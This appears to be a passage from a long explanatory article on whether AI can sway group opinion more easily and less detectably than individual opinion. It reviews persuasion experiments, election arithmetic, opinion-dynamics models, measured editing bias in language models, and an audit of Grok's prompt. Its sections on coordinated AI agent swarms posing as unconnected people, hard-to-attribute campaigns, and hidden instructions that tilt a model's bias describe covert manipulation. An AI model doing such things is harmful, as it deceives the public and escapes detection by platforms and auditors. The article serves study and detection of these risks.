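# Whether AI can influence groups more easily, and with less chance of detection, than individuals

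## What it means to influence a group rather than a person

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can change what people believe, say and do, and researchers have mostly studied that influence one person at a time. In these studies, a volunteer gives an opinion before and after reading an AI-written text or talking with an AI system. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) concluded from such experiments that AI systems often persuade at least as well as people with no special skill in persuasion.

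People also hold opinions as members of groups. They vote in the same elections, settle on shared conventions and discuss whatever those around them are discussing. An AI system might affect any of these. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated AI systems can deliberately steer the beliefs of a whole population, and that platforms will struggle to detect it. These claims about ease and detection are hard to test until it is clear what "easier" and "harder to detect" mean.

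### The basic terms

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to carry out language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. An AI agent can also use tools, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. This matters for groups because an agent can run a social media account and join a discussion among people who never asked for its help, whereas an assistant usually answers the person who consults it.

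Researchers who model groups often write an opinion as a number from 0 to 1. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses 0 for "against" and 1 for "in favor", so a person at 0.6 leans mildly in favor. Other studies use a scale from 0 to 100, on which a move from 40 to 45 is a rise of five percentage points.

In this field, a social network is a set of people and the ties between them, whether or not they use a social media platform. Each tie can carry a weight that represents how much one person's opinion counts with another. Tsirtsis and colleagues make the weights on each person's ties add up to 1, so someone who listens equally to two friends gives each a weight of 0.5. Ties can also run in only one direction, as when fans may adopt the views of a singer who doesn't know they exist.

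### Why effects on people and outcomes for groups can come apart

An individual-level effect is the change that contact with an AI system causes in one person's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers usually report it as an average over people tested separately in a randomised experiment. Suppose an experiment randomly splits 1,000 people into two equal groups. The treatment group talks with an AI system that argues for a policy, and the control group talks with it about something unrelated. If average support for the policy ends at 55% in the treatment group and 50% in the control group, the effect is five percentage points.

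Each participant has two potential outcomes, one with the conversation and one without, and researchers can observe only one of them (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*). They therefore use a control group to estimate what would have happened to the other participants, on average, without the conversation. This works because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

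This reasoning normally assumes that one participant's treatment has no effect on anybody else. The assumption is usually safe in a laboratory full of strangers, but it often fails among friends. Bhadra and Schweinberger give the example of a company that shows some teenagers an advertisement for designer clothes. A teenager who sees it may forward it to a friend, which they call spillover. Or the teenager may buy the clothes, and a friend who has never seen the advertisement may admire them and buy some too, which they call contagion. In a broader sense, spillover covers any effect that people in the treatment group pass on to people outside it, including both of these. Each person has two potential outcomes if there is no spillover, but if there is, a person's outcome may depend on who else received the treatment, and there are 1,024 possible ways to assign the treatment in a group of ten.

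A group-level outcome is a property of the whole group, such as its average opinion, its shared convention, the result of its vote or the topic it is discussing. It depends on the individuals, but it does not always change in proportion to how many of them change. In a town of 1,000 voters split 505 to 495, the result flips if six people on the winning side change their minds, but 200 people on each side could switch without changing the totals.

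Real elections come close to both cases. The Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2000* gives George W. Bush 2,912,790 votes in Florida and Al Gore 2,912,253. Nearly six million people voted, and Gore would have won the state if 269 of Bush's voters had chosen him instead. For the opposite case, the British Election Study's *How we're almost all swingers now* found that many individual voters switched parties in 2010 even though the parties' overall performance changed relatively little. Its *Voter Volatility* (2019) reported that 33% of voters switched between the 2015 and 2017 elections. Some moved from Labour to the Conservatives and others from the Conservatives to Labour, and moves like these partly cancel out in the totals.

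The size of the change in each person's opinion can also mislead. If people vote yes whenever their opinion is above 0.5, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes a vote, but a move from 0.1 to 0.4 does not. An experiment that measured changes in opinion would record the second person as far more persuaded.

When people watch one another before they act, two groups with almost the same average willingness to act can behave very differently. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd, which Macy and Evtushenko (2020) retell in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, one needs a single other rioter, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and eventually all 100 take part. But if the person who needed one other rioter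 is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person riots alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others.

Real crowds are probably less delicate than the one in this example. When Macy and Evtushenko let the simulated people occasionally act against their own thresholds, most of the unpredictability disappeared. There is still a gap, though, between what individuals are inclined to do and what the group does.

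### Three meanings of "easier"

Talking to one person takes fewer resources than talking to a million, so a fair test compares two ways of reaching the same group-level outcome: working on the group as a whole, or persuading enough of its members separately. The group approach could have an advantage in what the influencer needs to know, how much each person has to change, or the total resources required.

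A persuader who works person by person may want to know each one's age, worries and present opinion in order to adapt the message, which is called personalisation. Somebody who wants to move a group might need only one message for everyone, or rough facts about the group. How much of an advantage this is depends on how much personalisation helps. If a generic message persuades one person nearly as well as a tailored one, someone persuading individuals doesn't need to know much about them either. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. In a simulation in Grisold and Schneider's *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model that agreed or disagreed with its simulated users had more influence on them when it had a profile of each one, which suggests that knowledge of individuals still matters in groups.

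A nudge of two percentage points per person may be too small for anyone to notice in their own thinking, yet enough to decide a close vote. The effect could also grow if each person who shifts a little then influences their friends a little. For either to happen, the nudges have to be in the same direction, because random ones leave the average roughly where it started.

Total cost covers everything the influencer pays for, including computing, accounts, staff time and access to an audience. Language models have made persuasive text cheap to write, but Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing it often costs more than producing it. The company behind a popular assistant already has an audience, whereas an outside campaigner has to buy or build one. Spending below some minimum may also have no effect. In a simulated discussion among 200 human-like participants, He and colleagues found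 no detectable effect from 5 or 20 AI agents, but did find one from 40.

Influencing a group can be "easier" in one of these senses but not in another. In Granovetter's crowd, a tiny change in one person is enough to turn a lone rioter into a riot of 100, but anyone trying to cause this has to know exactly which person to change. Flooding a forum with hundreds of automated accounts takes little knowledge of its members but may take a lot of money.

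### Two meanings of "harder to detect"

People may not notice that a group's opinion has shifted, or they may notice the shift but fail to find who or what caused it. Repeated surveys, compared with an estimate of what would have happened anyway, can help detect a shift. Tracing its cause takes other evidence, such as account records, posting times, or tests of the AI system.

Detecting a change in a group's opinions doesn't guarantee detecting a campaign to influence them, or the reverse. A polling company may record a five-point swing on immigration but be unable to tell whether an AI campaign or a change in the news caused it. A platform may expose a network of fake accounts and identify its operator, while nobody can tell whether the network changed anyone's mind.

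He and colleagues argue that each message from a coordinated set of AI agents can look like an ordinary post, so that the influence shows only in the overall distribution of opinions. They also describe an "attribution problem": a few very active agents can produce the same result as many moderately active ones, which makes it hard to infer the operation from its result. Tsirtsis and colleagues are more concerned about "slow and undetected effects" on collective opinion.

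Change in one person is hard to spot because people misremember what they used to think, and few keep a record. But a single conversation leaves a transcript, and an experimenter can compare the person's answers with those of a control group. When a whole country uses the same assistant, it is hard to say who the control group would be. A large survey can still detect a shift in a group that would be invisible in any one respondent, because averaging over thousands of people removes much of the week-to-week variation in individual answers.

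### Deliberate campaigns and unplanned influence

In a deliberate campaign, an operator such as a government, a party or a company uses AI to reach a goal. The operator might use a large set of AI agents that pose as unconnected people, which some researchers call an AI swarm. He and colleagues have this case in mind.

Influence can also arise without any plan. Grisold and Schneider use the term "invisible hand" for the way the same few assistants, consulted by millions of people, gradually shape what seems normal or reasonable. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who drafts a mildly positive post about AI in education and presses a button to improve it. The model returns a more enthusiastic version, which the user publishes. Nobody set out to promote AI in schools, but if the model has a directional bias, meaning that it consistently pushes texts toward one side, its use by millions of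 people may tilt public discussion the same way.

Some cases fall between the two. Grisold and Schneider mention governments suspected of planting slanted material where AI developers will collect it as training data. A developer's assistant would then spread a bias chosen by the government rather than the developer.

Whether influence is planned affects what investigators can detect. A campaign has an operator, who has reasons to hide and may leave traces. Unplanned influence may come only from a property of a model. An auditor could find that property by testing the model, but not by searching for fake accounts, because the accounts belong to real people. Intention also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act classes systems *intended* to influence elections or voting as high-risk, and Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that a post-editing feature falls outside that category because swaying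 votes is not its stated purpose.

### The two claims, and the evidence that would count against them

The question contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that AI can bring about a group-level outcome with less knowledge of each member, less change in each member, or fewer total resources than it would need to persuade enough members separately. The second is that people are less likely to notice the resulting shift, or its source, than a comparable change in individuals.

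| Sense of the claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Less knowledge of each person | Tailored messages move groups much further than generic ones, or influence works only through particular people whom the influencer must first identify |
| Less change per person | Small changes fade or cancel as people talk to one another, and the group moves no further than the separate effects would predict |
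| Lower total cost | Reaching the audience costs more than AI saves on writing, or small operations achieve nothing |
| The shift goes unseen | Ordinary surveys reliably pick up shifts of the size that AI produces |
| The source goes unfound | Investigators or auditors regularly identify the operator or the biased system before the group has moved far |

The studies that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews usually test one user at a time, so they measure effects on individuals but not what participants later pass on to others. Simulations include a group, but its members are artificial. Grisold and Schneider used language models to play the people in their discussions, and they acknowledge that many of their assumptions about groups come from research on individuals. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran their model on the real pattern of ties among about 80,000 Twitter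 users, but they invented the starting opinions and used a formula for how people respond to one another. They call for a large study on a live platform to measure how AI bias affects a real network.

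## How far AI moves one person, and how small changes add up

Experiments on one person at a time cannot show what a group will do, but they offer a starting point by measuring how far a conversation with an AI system moves someone's opinion. If the shift is large, or if the system can produce it without knowing much about the person, individual changes could add up to a different outcome for the group, even if its members never talk to one another.

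### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or AI persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so any difference between this group and the others comes from the persuasion rather than from chatting.

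Ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 percentage points further than the control conversation did, and AI beat these workers by 8.2 points. To find stronger opponents, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth, whom AI beat by 5.6 points. They also brought in 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the average for AI.

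This advantage seems to come from the amount of material AI can produce. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, though possibly by chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers also slowed one version of the AI to about 92 seconds per reply and cut its messages to about 55 words, which eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters.

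The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

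The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, after talking with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. People may be harder to persuade when they are giving away more than a pound.

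AI's advantage over expert humans therefore seems to come from writing dense text quickly, rather than from unusual insight into the person reading it. A computer can produce such text for a million people about as easily as for one.

### How much the persuader needs to know

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much personalisation adds to a model's persuasive effect. Their experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers used a model trained on earlier conversations and the participants' age, gender, party and other details. They also built another model that used all this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible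 replies. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no version of it added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, seem to have found the opposite. In four studies with 1,788 participants, they concluded that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a person's psychology were more influential than untailored ones. In their first experiment, an OpenAI model wrote pairs of short iPhone advertisements, such as one for somebody "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for somebody "reserved and quiet". Participants judged which advertisement in each pair was more effective, and filled in a personality questionnaire. Extraverts tended to prefer the one written for extraverts.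 Conscientious people and people open to new experiences also preferred the versions written for them, but the researchers found no such pattern for agreeableness.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Someone may prefer one iPhone advertisement to another without being any more likely to buy an iPhone. Chen, Kalla and colleagues warn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that how persuasive a message seems is a poor guide to how much it changes attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments measured people's opinions after the conversation and compared them with a control group's.

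The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the message used for comparison. The iPhone experiment compared an advertisement for extraverts with one for introverts, so part of the gap may reflect how badly the wrong advertisement suited the reader. A campaigner would normally choose between a tailored message and a good general one. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts made that comparison in 2024, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They gave GPT-4 political and demographic facts about its readers, and on average its tailored messages were no more persuasive than the best untargeted one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports attitude changes of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customised messages did better than a single generic message.

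A profile is probably even less useful in conversation, because an AI system that starts with no information about someone can answer their objections as they type them. The writer of a short advertisement has to guess in advance what will appeal.

Earlier research on human-made advertising supports this. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) studied whether campaigns gain from matching political advertisements to voters' characteristics. According to MIT Sloan, matching on several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than matching on one. A campaign may therefore benefit from dividing voters into broad groups but gain little more from detailed data on each voter.

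If so, someone who persuades people separately needs detailed profiles only slightly more than someone who tries to influence the whole group. This applies to the wording of messages but not to the choice of whom to approach, since knowing that a particular voter is undecided could still save a campaign a great deal of effort.

### What happens when the subject is a vote

Voters usually know more about a presidential candidate than about a policy proposal they have just read, and many already have a firm loyalty. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots arguing for one side could move voters during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris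 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. The pro-Harris effect was about four times as large as the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested in the two previous presidential elections.

The 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles were much easier to persuade. Among people who supported the other side, attitudes and voting intentions shifted by about 10 points. The researchers also tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). AI may therefore have more influence where party loyalty is weaker, although the experiments differed in other ways.

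A shift of a few points on a scale does not always change how someone intends to vote. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told reporters that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These rates can be used to estimate how such an effect could change a whole vote.

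### How small changes flip a result

Suppose 1,000 people are about to vote, 520 for option A and 480 for option B. If 21 of A's supporters switch to B, B wins 501 to 499. Now suppose an AI system talks with all 520 of A's original supporters, and each has a 5% chance of switching, whatever the others do. That is slightly above the American rate and half the rate in Canada and Poland.

On average, 26 people will switch, because 5% of 520 is 26. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the square root of 520 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5. B needs 21 switches to win, which is about one standard deviation below the average. By exact calculation, B has an 87% chance of winning.

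Yet nobody could predict with certainty whether a particular supporter of A would switch. The best guess for each person would be "no", which would be right 95% of the time. But the guess that none of the 520 people would switch would almost certainly be wrong.

The contrast grows with the size of the electorate. With a million voters in the same proportions, an average of 26,000 people switch and B needs 20,001. The standard deviation is only about 157, because random variation grows with the square root of the number of voters, while the average grows in proportion to that number. B would lose only if switches fell about 38 standard deviations below average, so B is nearly certain to win.

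The individual changes can also be small. Suppose the 520 supporters of A have opinions spread evenly between 50 and 100, where anything below 50 means a vote for B. Moving each of them down by 2.5 points switches 26 votes to B. Real opinions are often less evenly spread. If most of A's supporters are close to 100, the same shift will switch few votes, but if many are just above 50, it will switch more.

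In this example the group is no easier to move than its members are. The result is the sum of 520 separate attempts at persuasion, and no effect passes from one voter to another. The persuader never has to find out which 26 people will switch, but without knowing this they need to hold about 520 conversations. Somebody who knew exactly which voters a conversation would win over could stop after 21.

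Cheap AI makes that trade attractive. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs per conversation, so 520 conversations would cost $26. A campaign that paid human canvassers would have a much stronger reason to find the likely switchers first. But the five cents doesn't include the cost of getting people to talk to the AI.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the AI reaches every supporter of A, that people pay as much attention as experiment participants do, that nobody argues for the other side, that the effect lasts until the vote, and that people respond independently. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

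| Change to the example | Average net switches to B among 1,000 voters | Chance that B wins | Chance that B wins with a million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 87% | Nearly certain |
| The AI reaches only half of A's supporters | 13 | About 2% | Nearly zero |
| The effect outside an experiment is 14% as strong | 3.6 | Nearly zero | Nearly zero |
| A rival AI gives each supporter of B a 5% chance of switching to A | 2 | Under 1% | Nearly zero |
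| Two-thirds of those who switch change back before the vote | 8.7 | Under 0.1% | Nearly zero |
| Everyone's chance of switching is either 8% or 2%, and both are equally likely | 26 | About 50% | About 50% |

In the million-voter example, B needs 3.85% of A's supporters to switch. If 5% of those who talk with the AI switch, it has to talk with about 77% of A's supporters. Getting that many people to take part could be hard. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot about politics. One version, which offered a dollar for taking part, reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

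The researchers estimated that showing this advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. That is far more than the 537 votes that decided Florida in 2000, but a campaign would need them in the right states. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that studies of online influence have paid too little attention to how many people see a message. A company that runs a popular assistant can reach people far more easily, because many of its users already ask it about politics.

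Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, against $100 for conventional video advertising. This does not establish that AI is cheaper, because they assumed that advertisements have only 1% of the effect in real life that they have in a survey, but that chatbots keep their full effect. The 1% was the most pessimistic answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they consulted. At the median answer, 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

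**Attention.** Participants in these experiments are paid volunteers who know they are supposed to read the messages. Those in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In ordinary life, people can close the window. The experts' 14% estimate was for video advertisements that viewers cannot skip, and nobody knows the right figure for chatbots. If it were similar, a 5% switching rate would fall to 0.7%. The AI could then overturn a lead of only about 0.7 percentage points, even if it talked with every one of A's supporters.

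Evidence from real campaigns supports this caution. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on contact between campaigns and voters in American general elections, and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found two rare exceptions. In the first, a candidate took an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying voters it could persuade. This suggests that knowledge about individuals can matter a great deal, even if tailoring the wording to each of them does not. In the second, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

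Conversational AI might be more persuasive than traditional campaigning. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in a survey and found them about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But if an advertisement has almost no effect on a real election, a chatbot could be several times as persuasive and still change few votes. All of these comparisons come from surveys, and only a field experiment during a real campaign could show whether chatbots change more votes than advertisements do.

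**Competition.** The chatbots in these experiments argued for one side and no opponent replied in the same conversation, but real voters hear from both sides. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) collected 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Campaigns that already test their advertisements this much are unlikely to let only their opponents use chatbots.

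In the table, a rival of equal skill cancels almost the whole effect. Real rivals may be unequal even when they use the same technology, as the American results of 3.9 and 1.51 points suggest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also found that chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for a policy than against it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that if both sides depend on the same few AI companies, those companies could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Buying advertising doesn't give a campaign a comparable way to silence its opponent.

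About a third of the shift that Lin and colleagues measured was still present weeks later, according to Petrova. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% remained after a month. Among the 2,782 participants in their 2026 study who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

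A persuader who wants to change a vote therefore has good reason to act shortly before it. Someone who wants to change public opinion lastingly would probably have to repeat the conversations, but researchers don't yet know whether repetition maintains the effect, strengthens it or makes people tired of the subject. An assistant that people consult every week could easily influence them repeatedly, whereas a campaign would have to win their attention each time.

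The result in the million-voter example is nearly certain only if people respond independently, so that unusually high and low numbers of switches cancel out. But an AI system may use the same arguments with everyone. Those arguments might persuade 8% of people if they suit the mood of the moment, but only 2% if a scandal has just discredited them. The average of the two is still 5%, but talking to more people no longer makes the result more certain, because the same circumstances affect them all. Thousands of human canvassers, each arguing in their own way, would probably spread this risk better than a single model.

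Voters also talk to one another, and a friend might talk somebody out of switching or switch too after hearing about it. In either case, the 26 votes in the example would no longer follow directly from the 5% in an experiment.

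## When AI edits what people say to each other

An AI system can also reach voters through the messages they send one another. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a feature that rewrote users' posts to improve them, and X lets readers ask its assistant, Grok, to explain a post. Neither feature is designed to argue with anyone. But if the AI tilted each message slightly to one side, people who read the messages might shift their views a little and then write slightly different messages of their own, which the AI would tilt again.

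Whether this effect grows or fades depends on how people respond to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied it with a standard model from opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people influence one another's opinions.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990. Each person has a starting opinion that never changes and a current opinion that does. A survey of the field, *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), describes the fixed opinion as private and the changing one as the opinion a person expresses. In every round, each person takes a weighted average:

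new opinion = L × own starting opinion + (1 − L) × average opinion of the people they listen to

L stands for stubbornness, the weight a person gives their starting opinion. Suppose Maya starts at 0.6 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), has a stubbornness of 0.3, and listens equally to two friends at 0.2 and 0.4. Her friends' average is 0.3, so her new opinion is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39.

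Her friends' opinions change in the same round, because they listen to people too. In the next round, Maya combines their new opinions with her original 0.6, not with 0.39. Her starting opinion keeps influencing her, so the group usually settles into stable disagreement. If everyone's stubbornness were zero, a well-connected group would normally end up agreeing.

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that this model is the only one of its kind with a consistent series of human experiments behind it. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), those experiments involved small and medium-size groups.

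Other researchers have measured how people respond to one another's answers. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) recorded how 59 people revised their answers to factual questions after seeing another person's answer and how confident that person was. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, Chacoma and Zanette (2015) compared 85 people's numerical answers to 20 questions before and after social influence. They also complained that most mathematical models of opinion had little evidence behind them.

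It is therefore reasonable to think that people often move partway toward the opinions around them, but much less certain that one formula describes both a small laboratory group and thousands of people arguing about abortion online.

### Adding an AI editor

Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI system that edits every message before anyone else sees it. In the simplest version, it changes an opinion x into

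f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit. If m is 0.9 and v is 0.8, a post at 0.5 becomes 0.53 and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.89. The editor pulls every post toward 0.8, much as if everyone had an extra friend whose opinion never changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this friend an "invisible neighbor".

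If the group's average starting opinion is a, one round of editing changes the average message by (1 − m)(v − a), the one-off bias. With a = 0.5, the bias is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

A short formula gives the group's final shift if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, meaning that the weights other people place on each person add up to 1. Friends who give each other's opinions equal weight can meet the second condition, but a celebrity with a million followers doesn't. When influence is balanced, everyone has the same total influence, so the average opinion that people hear equals the average opinion in the messages.

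Let A be the group's average once it has stopped changing. The average message after editing is then mA + (1 − m)v, and the model's rule becomes

A = La + (1 − L)[mA + (1 − m)v]

Without an AI editor, m is 1 and the solution is A = a. Discussion changes individual opinions but leaves the average where it started. With an editor, solving for A and subtracting a gives

A − a = (1 − m)(v − a) × (1 − L) / [L + (1 − L)(1 − m)]

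The part before the fraction is the one-off bias, and the fraction is the amplification factor. In the example, the factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 1.89, so the one-off bias of 0.03 becomes a final shift of about 0.057, which moves the average from 0.5 to 0.557.

The extra movement builds up over several rounds. In the first, people read messages that average 0.53, but because they are stubborn, their own average rises only to 0.521. Their next messages average 0.521 before the AI raises them to about 0.549, which brings the group's average to 0.534. Each round adds 63% as much as the round before, because 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The additions of 0.021, 0.013, 0.008 and so on total about 0.057, nearly all of it within ten rounds.

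The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness (L) | Amplification factor | Final shift | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.142 | 0.642 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.019 | 0.519 |

The group shifts by more than the bias in a single round of edits only if m(1 − L) is greater than L. With m at 0.9, stubbornness (L) has to be below about 0.47. The model therefore supports the claim that groups can move with less change per person, but only when people give the opinions around them more weight than their own starting point.

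This effect also depends on the AI editing every message in every round. If the platform removed the editor, the shift in the example would shrink by 30% per round until it almost disappeared, because nobody's starting opinion ever changed. Real people might keep some of their new opinions.

### How language models edit political posts

To find out whether real AI systems have such a bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models from five families. They asked the models to improve people's Twitter posts on 13 contested topics, or to turn single-sentence arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. A set of automatic classifiers then scored each text's position on its topic from 0 to 1. The classifiers matched the known position of human-written posts about 87% of the time.

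Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, moved posts toward "in favor" on feminism, abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and toward "against" on atheism. The other models mostly had similar biases, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, different assistants may still push their users in the same direction.

Those results exclude edits that reversed the writer's position, because few people would publish them. Such reversals were common and mostly went in one direction. On feminism, Gemma turned 61% of opposing posts into supportive ones, but fewer than 1% of supportive posts into opposing ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model, made far fewer reversals, but its rates for the same two changes were also lopsided, at 19% and about 1%.

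Some of these edits look more like misreadings than expressions of opinion. One user posted sarcastically about cracking ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model rewrote the post as a sincere warning about the Arctic, with a hashtag calling for climate action. Mistakes like this can still tilt a debate if the AI misreads one side more often than the other.

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to find its editing bias. The opinions models stated directly correlated only moderately with the bias in their edits (0.41, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When asked for a statement on atheism, models wrote favorably about it, but they tended to edit posts against it. An auditor would therefore have to compare posts before and after editing.

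A company could also choose the direction of the bias. When the researchers added a hidden instruction telling Gemma that it held conservative views, its bias in favor of abortion weakened. As they made the instruction more strongly conservative, the bias reversed.

### The simulated Twitter network

On Twitter, influence often runs in only one direction, so the short formula no longer applies exactly. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated about 80,000 Twitter users, gave them different levels of stubbornness, and let only some use the AI editor. They also replaced the straight-line formula for the AI with a curve they estimated from Gemma's actual edits.

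The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and it moved further when more people used the editor. When 60% of users did so in simulations of the abortion debate, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favored the smaller side, which is also when a small shift is most likely to change which side has the majority.

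The amplification factor of 8.9 is the highest across many settings, not a typical result. In the short formula, the factor is always below (1 − L)/L, where L is stubbornness, the weight people give their own starting opinion. A factor of 8.9 would therefore require L to be about 0.1 or less, and few people are likely to give their starting opinion on abortion so little weight. Even a factor of 8.9 would turn a one-off bias of 0.005 into a shift of only about 0.045.

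### One instruction to Grok

An AI system can also change how people read a post that its author wrote without AI. X's "Explain this post" feature prompts Grok for a few short points of context. In the model, this explanation has the same effect as an edit, because readers respond to the post and the explanation together.

Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, along with the instructions that X has published for the feature. They repeated this five times for each post and collected 1,170 claims, which another AI model sorted into pro-choice, pro-life and neutral. Of the claims Grok made about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support between the two kinds of post at 24 percentage points, with a plausible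 range of 9 to 38.

They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The bias came mainly from the third, an instruction for Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being bold and not caring what others think.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

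A reader can't see this bias in one explanation, because it appears only in a comparison of many explanations of posts from both sides. Outsiders could find the cause because X had published its instructions. If a company keeps its instructions secret, outsiders can still measure a bias in the answers, but tracing it to a particular sentence is much harder.

The audit was also narrow. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, and the researchers used Grok through its developer interface rather than through X. They did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

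### What happens when people write with AI

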